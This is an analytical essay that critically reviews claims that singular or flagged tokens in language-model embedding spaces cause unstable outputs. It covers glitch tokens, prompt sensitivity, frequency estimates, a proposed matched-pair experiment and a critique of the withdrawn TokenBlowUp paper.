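These kinds of variation are independent, so evidence for one is not evidence for the others. A model that answers every question by choosing "yes" or "no" at random varies a lot between runs, but rewording the question doesn't change the odds of either answer. A model that always picks its most likely token gives the same answer on every run, but rewording the question may change that answer. Two models can each be unaffected by rewording and still disagree on every question.

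The earlier text measures none of them. It cites studies of prompt sensitivity from 2023 and 2024, which predate the tests and so could not compare flagged tokens with others. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have made that comparison either.

### The 2024 claim about fluency

In 2024, Robinson and colleagues wrote that dimension and curvature "correlate with generative fluency". But they did not measure fluency, such as by an error rate or a score on a set of questions, so they could not calculate a correlation. They based the claim on comparing tokens that contain a digit with tokens that do not.

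GPT-2's numeric tokens lie close together, possibly on a low-dimensional manifold. A transformer is a continuous function, so it tends to send nearby tokens to nearby outputs. The paper concludes that GPT-2 treats numbers as interchangeable and is therefore poor at mathematics. Llemma and Mistral have few numeric tokens, which lie further apart, and the paper links this to their better handling of numbers.

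The three models compared differ in many other ways. Llemma and Mistral are more than fifty times as large as GPT-2, and Llemma had extra training in mathematics. The models also split numbers differently. Llemma has 44 numeric tokens, so it has to build at least half of the 90 two-digit numbers from shorter pieces, while GPT-2 has to learn many longer numbers as separate items. That difference could affect arithmetic regardless of the dimension around each token.

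The evidence on curvature is no stronger. In GPT-2, the median curvature is much closer to zero for numeric tokens (−2.4) than for other tokens, but the two groups differ only modestly in Mistral and hardly at all in Llemma.

The fluency argument also fits poorly with the prediction of instability. Under the fluency argument, GPT-2 is weak with numbers because its tokens are arranged smoothly, while Llemma and Mistral have an advantage because many of their numeric tokens are isolated. But a vocabulary that mixes isolated tokens with higher-dimensional regions is not a manifold, and both papers give this as a reason to expect unstable behaviour. The two arguments are compatible, since a model can be both accurate and unstable, but without measurements almost any behaviour would fit one or the other.

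A test within GPT-2 alone would avoid the differences between models. Researchers could ask the model to continue short number sequences, record the error rate for each numeric token, and compare it with the token's local dimension. They would have to control for how often each number occurs in text.

Curry and colleagues found that the local dimension in their game-playing agent generally rose sharply before the agent reached a coin, and they suggest that a high dimension marks situations that are complex for the agent. This finding does not show how much the agent's actions would vary if the image changed slightly.

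### Prompt sensitivity

Language models often respond differently to prompts with the same meaning. The open question is whether flagged tokens contribute to this.

*Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) sorts 12,000 instructions into four groups, from consistently good to poor and unpredictable, by splitting the mean and standard deviation of their scores at the median. About half of the instructions therefore count as sensitive by construction, so the grouping can't show how common sensitivity is. It could still help test the claim that flagged tokens cause instability. If the claim is true, these tokens should be more common in the high-variation groups than in low-variation groups with similar mean scores.

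A model's output can also depend on how the same text is split into tokens. For example, a model may receive "playground" as one token or as "play" followed by "ground". Ayoobi, Armstrong and Mukherjee (2026), in *Say Anything but This*, point out that models may treat two such encodings as different words. *StochasTok* (2025) reports that a model trained with standard tokenization "quickly breaks down" when it receives alternative tokenizations of a prompt, and that a model trained with varied tokenizations was much more robust.

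The simplest explanation is that the first model had little training on the alternative encodings. The new training may also have changed the geometry of the embeddings, so a geometric cause is still possible. But the result shows that a model can be sensitive to its tokens for reasons that a manifold test would not detect.

*Probing the Embedding Space of Transformers via Minimal Token Perturbations* (2025) found that changing rare tokens shifts a model's internal representations more than changing common ones, and that the effect of a change grows in deeper layers. If flagged tokens are rarer than the tokens they are compared with, they could appear to cause instability that is actually due to their rarity.

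*How Stable is the Next Token?* introduces a measure of stability at the last step of generation, the Token Constraint Bound, which is the largest disturbance to a model's internal state that leaves its leading next-token prediction essentially unchanged. According to *Beyond Confidence* (2026), the bound follows the gap between the leading scores when the model is confident, and the flatness of the probability distribution when it is not. The bound depends on the geometry of the output vectors, whereas the manifold tests are applied to the input embedding table. It would be useful for testing whether flagged tokens in a prompt make predictions more fragile, but a low bound is not in itself evidence of a singularity.

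The evidence on differences between models is also indirect. Robinson and colleagues argue that prompts containing tokens near irregularities may not transfer from one model to another. Lee and colleagues found that some geometry carries over. They reused steering vectors, which researchers add to a model's internal state to change its behaviour, in a second model with a different latent dimension. This worked because models in the same family often arrange their tokens in similar relative directions. This result makes a general failure of transfer within a family less likely, but it concerns broad directions and could hold even if a few tokens behaved differently.

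### Glitch tokens

Glitch tokens are the clearest examples of single tokens that disrupt output. The best known is "SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that has its own entry in GPT-2's vocabulary. Some versions of GPT-3, which uses the same vocabulary, replied with an unrelated word such as "distribute" when users asked them to repeat the name.

The usual explanation is too little training, and it does not depend on the token being singular. Developers build the vocabulary from one collection of text and may train the model on another, or on a filtered version, so a string that was common in the first can be almost absent from the second. Training then hardly adjusts the token's embedding, and the model never learns how to respond to the token.

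The flagged tokens look quite different from known glitch tokens. GPT-2's list includes words such as "juvenile", "donor" and "ears", which must have occurred often in training. It doesn't include the well-known glitch tokens "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "petertodd". The flagged tokens most likely to be undertrained are a control character and a token for a single raw byte, both on Mistral's list. Nobody appears to have published a systematic comparison of flagged tokens and glitch tokens.

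Such a comparison would support the poster's suggestion that singularities may explain glitch tokens only if the overlap were large. If GPT-2 had 500 undertrained tokens, 68 tokens drawn at random would include 0.7 of them on average. An overlap of ten would be far above chance, but it would not show that singularities cause the erratic output. Undertrained tokens can lie in an unusually dense group, which could make the test reject, so lack of training could cause both the rejection and the erratic output. An overlap of zero would be only weak evidence against the suggestion, because the tests can miss real irregularities.

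Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Sticking to the Mean*, studied a related problem in models that turn sentences into vectors. Repeatedly inserting certain "sticky tokens" into sentences moved the measured similarity between sentences towards a particular value. They searched for such tokens in 40 versions of these models. Their work supports the general idea that individual tokens can disrupt a model, but it measured the effect on similarity scores, not on generated text.

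### How often prompts contain flagged tokens

The practical importance of the claim depends on how often users' prompts contain flagged tokens. If these tokens make up a share F of ordinary text and occur independently, the chance that a prompt of n tokens contains at least one is

1 − (1 − F)^n.

If all of GPT-2's tokens were equally common, F would be 68/50,257, or 0.135 per cent. A 500-token prompt would then have a 49 per cent chance of containing a flagged token, and a 50-token prompt about 7 per cent. If only the 19 fiber bundle rejections were counted, the chance for a 500-token prompt would be 17 per cent.

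But tokens are far from equally common. Under Zipf's law, a rough description of word frequencies, the r-th most common token has a frequency proportional to 1/r. In a vocabulary the size of GPT-2's, the 100 most common tokens would then make up about 45 per cent of all text, and the token in the middle of the ranking would be almost six times as rare as it would be if all tokens were equally common. If all 68 flagged tokens were that rare, a 500-token prompt would have only an 11 per cent chance of containing one.

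If the flagged tokens' ranks were instead spread evenly through the vocabulary, the chance would be about 31 per cent, and the most common flagged token would account for about a third of the expected occurrences. The estimate therefore depends heavily on a few tokens. GPT-2's list has no very common words, which suggests a figure below 31 per cent, but an accurate figure would require counting the tokens in a large collection of text.

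Such a count has to distinguish between tokens that look the same in print, because GPT-2 usually has separate tokens for a word with and without a space before it. The flagged token "efficient" is the version without a space, so it can occur in "energy-efficient" but normally not in "an efficient engine". About a third of the entries in GPT-2's list are of this kind, and counting whole words would overstate how often they occur.

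The chance that a prompt contains a flagged token also depends on its subject matter. A programmer is much more likely than a novelist to give Llemma a prompt containing "grep" or "clojure". Words tend to recur within a text, so a given number of flagged tokens will appear in fewer prompts than the formula predicts.

These estimates suggest that most short prompts contain no flagged tokens, so such tokens are unlikely to be the main reason models are sensitive to the wording of short prompts. The comparison in the abstract rarely applies to very long prompts, because both versions are likely to contain flagged tokens. If all tokens were equally frequent, a prompt that filled Mistral's 4,096-token window would have a 99 per cent chance of containing at least one flagged token.

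### A decisive experiment

A direct test could use pairs of short prompts that differ in one token. In some pairs, a flagged token would replace an unflagged token of similar meaning, such as "youngster" for "teenager". In the control pairs, both tokens would be unflagged, such as "sofa" and "couch". If singular tokens make outputs unstable, the output should change more in the first group than in the control pairs.

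Researchers should match the tokens in the two groups on frequency, word class, vector length and the density of nearby embeddings, and match the pairs on closeness of meaning. They should compare the token sequences as well as the text, because replacing a word can change how the tokenizer splits the words around it.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (2026) offers a simple measure of the change, the difference in a next token's log probability between two prompts with similar meanings. This requires choosing which next token to follow. The Jensen–Shannon divergence uses the probabilities of all tokens. If P and Q are the next-token distributions for the two prompts and M is their average, it is

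JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), where KL(P‖M) = Σ P(t) log₂[P(t)/M(t)].

The sum runs over all tokens t. The divergence is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no tokens in common. If one prompt gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" 0.4, and the other prompt reverses them, the divergence is only 0.03, although a model that always picks the most likely token would change its answer. Comparing probabilities shows whether a changed answer reflects a large shift or a near-tie.

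Each kind of instability needs its own comparison:

| Variation | What to compare | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Between runs | Random draws from one distribution | Chance that two draws differ, 1 − Σ P(t)² |
| Under rewording | Two prompts in one model | Jensen–Shannon divergence |
| Between models | One prompt in two models | Jensen–Shannon divergence, if the vocabularies match |

The model's probabilities for the first output token determine how often that token will differ between runs, so calculating this variation doesn't require running the prompt repeatedly. In the example with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, two runs would produce different first tokens 48 per cent of the time.

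A large divergence within a pair shows that the two prompts get different responses, but not which response is less stable. To find out, researchers could make the same further changes to both prompts and see which response changes more. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) has a suitable design, with 14 groups of prompts, each containing 16 versions of a question that keep the same meaning and one-token answer. The versions cover every combination of four changes: a paraphrase, a different constraint on the answer, an irrelevant preamble and a different output format. The paper uses them to study a model's internal states, not its token embeddings.

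Adding a choice between a flagged token and an unflagged synonym would produce 32 versions of each question, 16 with the flagged token and 16 without. If the abstract is right, the response should vary more across the versions with the flagged token. This would test the claim almost exactly as Robinson and colleagues state it.

Another test could keep the wording the same and move the token's embedding a small fixed distance in many random directions. The average divergence in the model's output would show how sensitive the model is to changes around that token. This avoids the differences in meaning between synonyms, but it would still require matched unflagged tokens and a range of sentences. If the model were no more sensitive around flagged tokens than around unflagged ones, that would be evidence against the proposed mechanism, even if some synonym swaps had large effects.

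The experiment would take little compute. It would need 79,200 short prompts for GPT-2, based on 66 distinct flagged tokens, five matched controls for each, 20 sentences per token and ten versions of every sentence. The main limit is the number of flagged tokens. Comparing the 66 tokens with their controls would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting an average difference of 0.35 standard deviations. Pooling the four models would reduce the detectable difference to about 0.2 standard deviations.

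Pythia would make the frequency control easier because its training text is public, but it has no fiber bundle rejections. The experiment should therefore also include GPT-2, using a public approximation of its training text. Known glitch tokens would serve as a check on the method, because a negative result for the flagged tokens would be weak evidence if the glitch tokens did not produce unstable responses either.

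### TokenBlowUp

*TokenBlowUp* (Zhao, 2025) takes the singularities as given and proposes a geometric repair. Its abstract says that they occur around tokens with several meanings and can make representations unstable, but the 2025 tests establish neither claim.

The repair uses a standard construction from algebraic geometry called a blow-up, which replaces a point with the set of all directions through it. For example, the lines y = x and y = −x cross at the origin. If we add each line's slope as a third coordinate, the first line moves to height 1 and the second to height −1, so they no longer meet. Zhao proposes that a token's different meanings correspond to different directions, and that a blow-up can separate them in the same way.

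In the proposed model, regular tokens keep their fixed embeddings. For a singular token, the model would combine the vectors of the surrounding tokens and use the direction of the result to select a meaning. Zhao requires this combination to ignore word order. The model would therefore select the same meaning for "set" in "set the table" and "the table set", where the surrounding words are the same, even though "set" is a verb in the first phrase and a noun in the second.

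The main theorem also has a gap. It states that after the blow-up, the local dimension is nearly constant at every radius up to a chosen limit, but the proof shows this only for sufficiently small radii. A larger ball may again contain points from several meanings. The proof also assumes that different meanings have different directions. For example, the curves y = x² and y = −x² touch at the origin with the same slope, so a single blow-up does not separate them.

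Zhao describes the paper as purely theoretical. He did not test the method on a language model, and he leaves open how to build the component that combines the context. Zhao posted the paper in July 2025 and withdrew it that October, explaining that several senior mathematicians had pointed out technical flaws, including a "weak connection" to applications in language models. The paper therefore provides no evidence that singular tokens make outputs unstable or that removing singularities would make outputs more stable.
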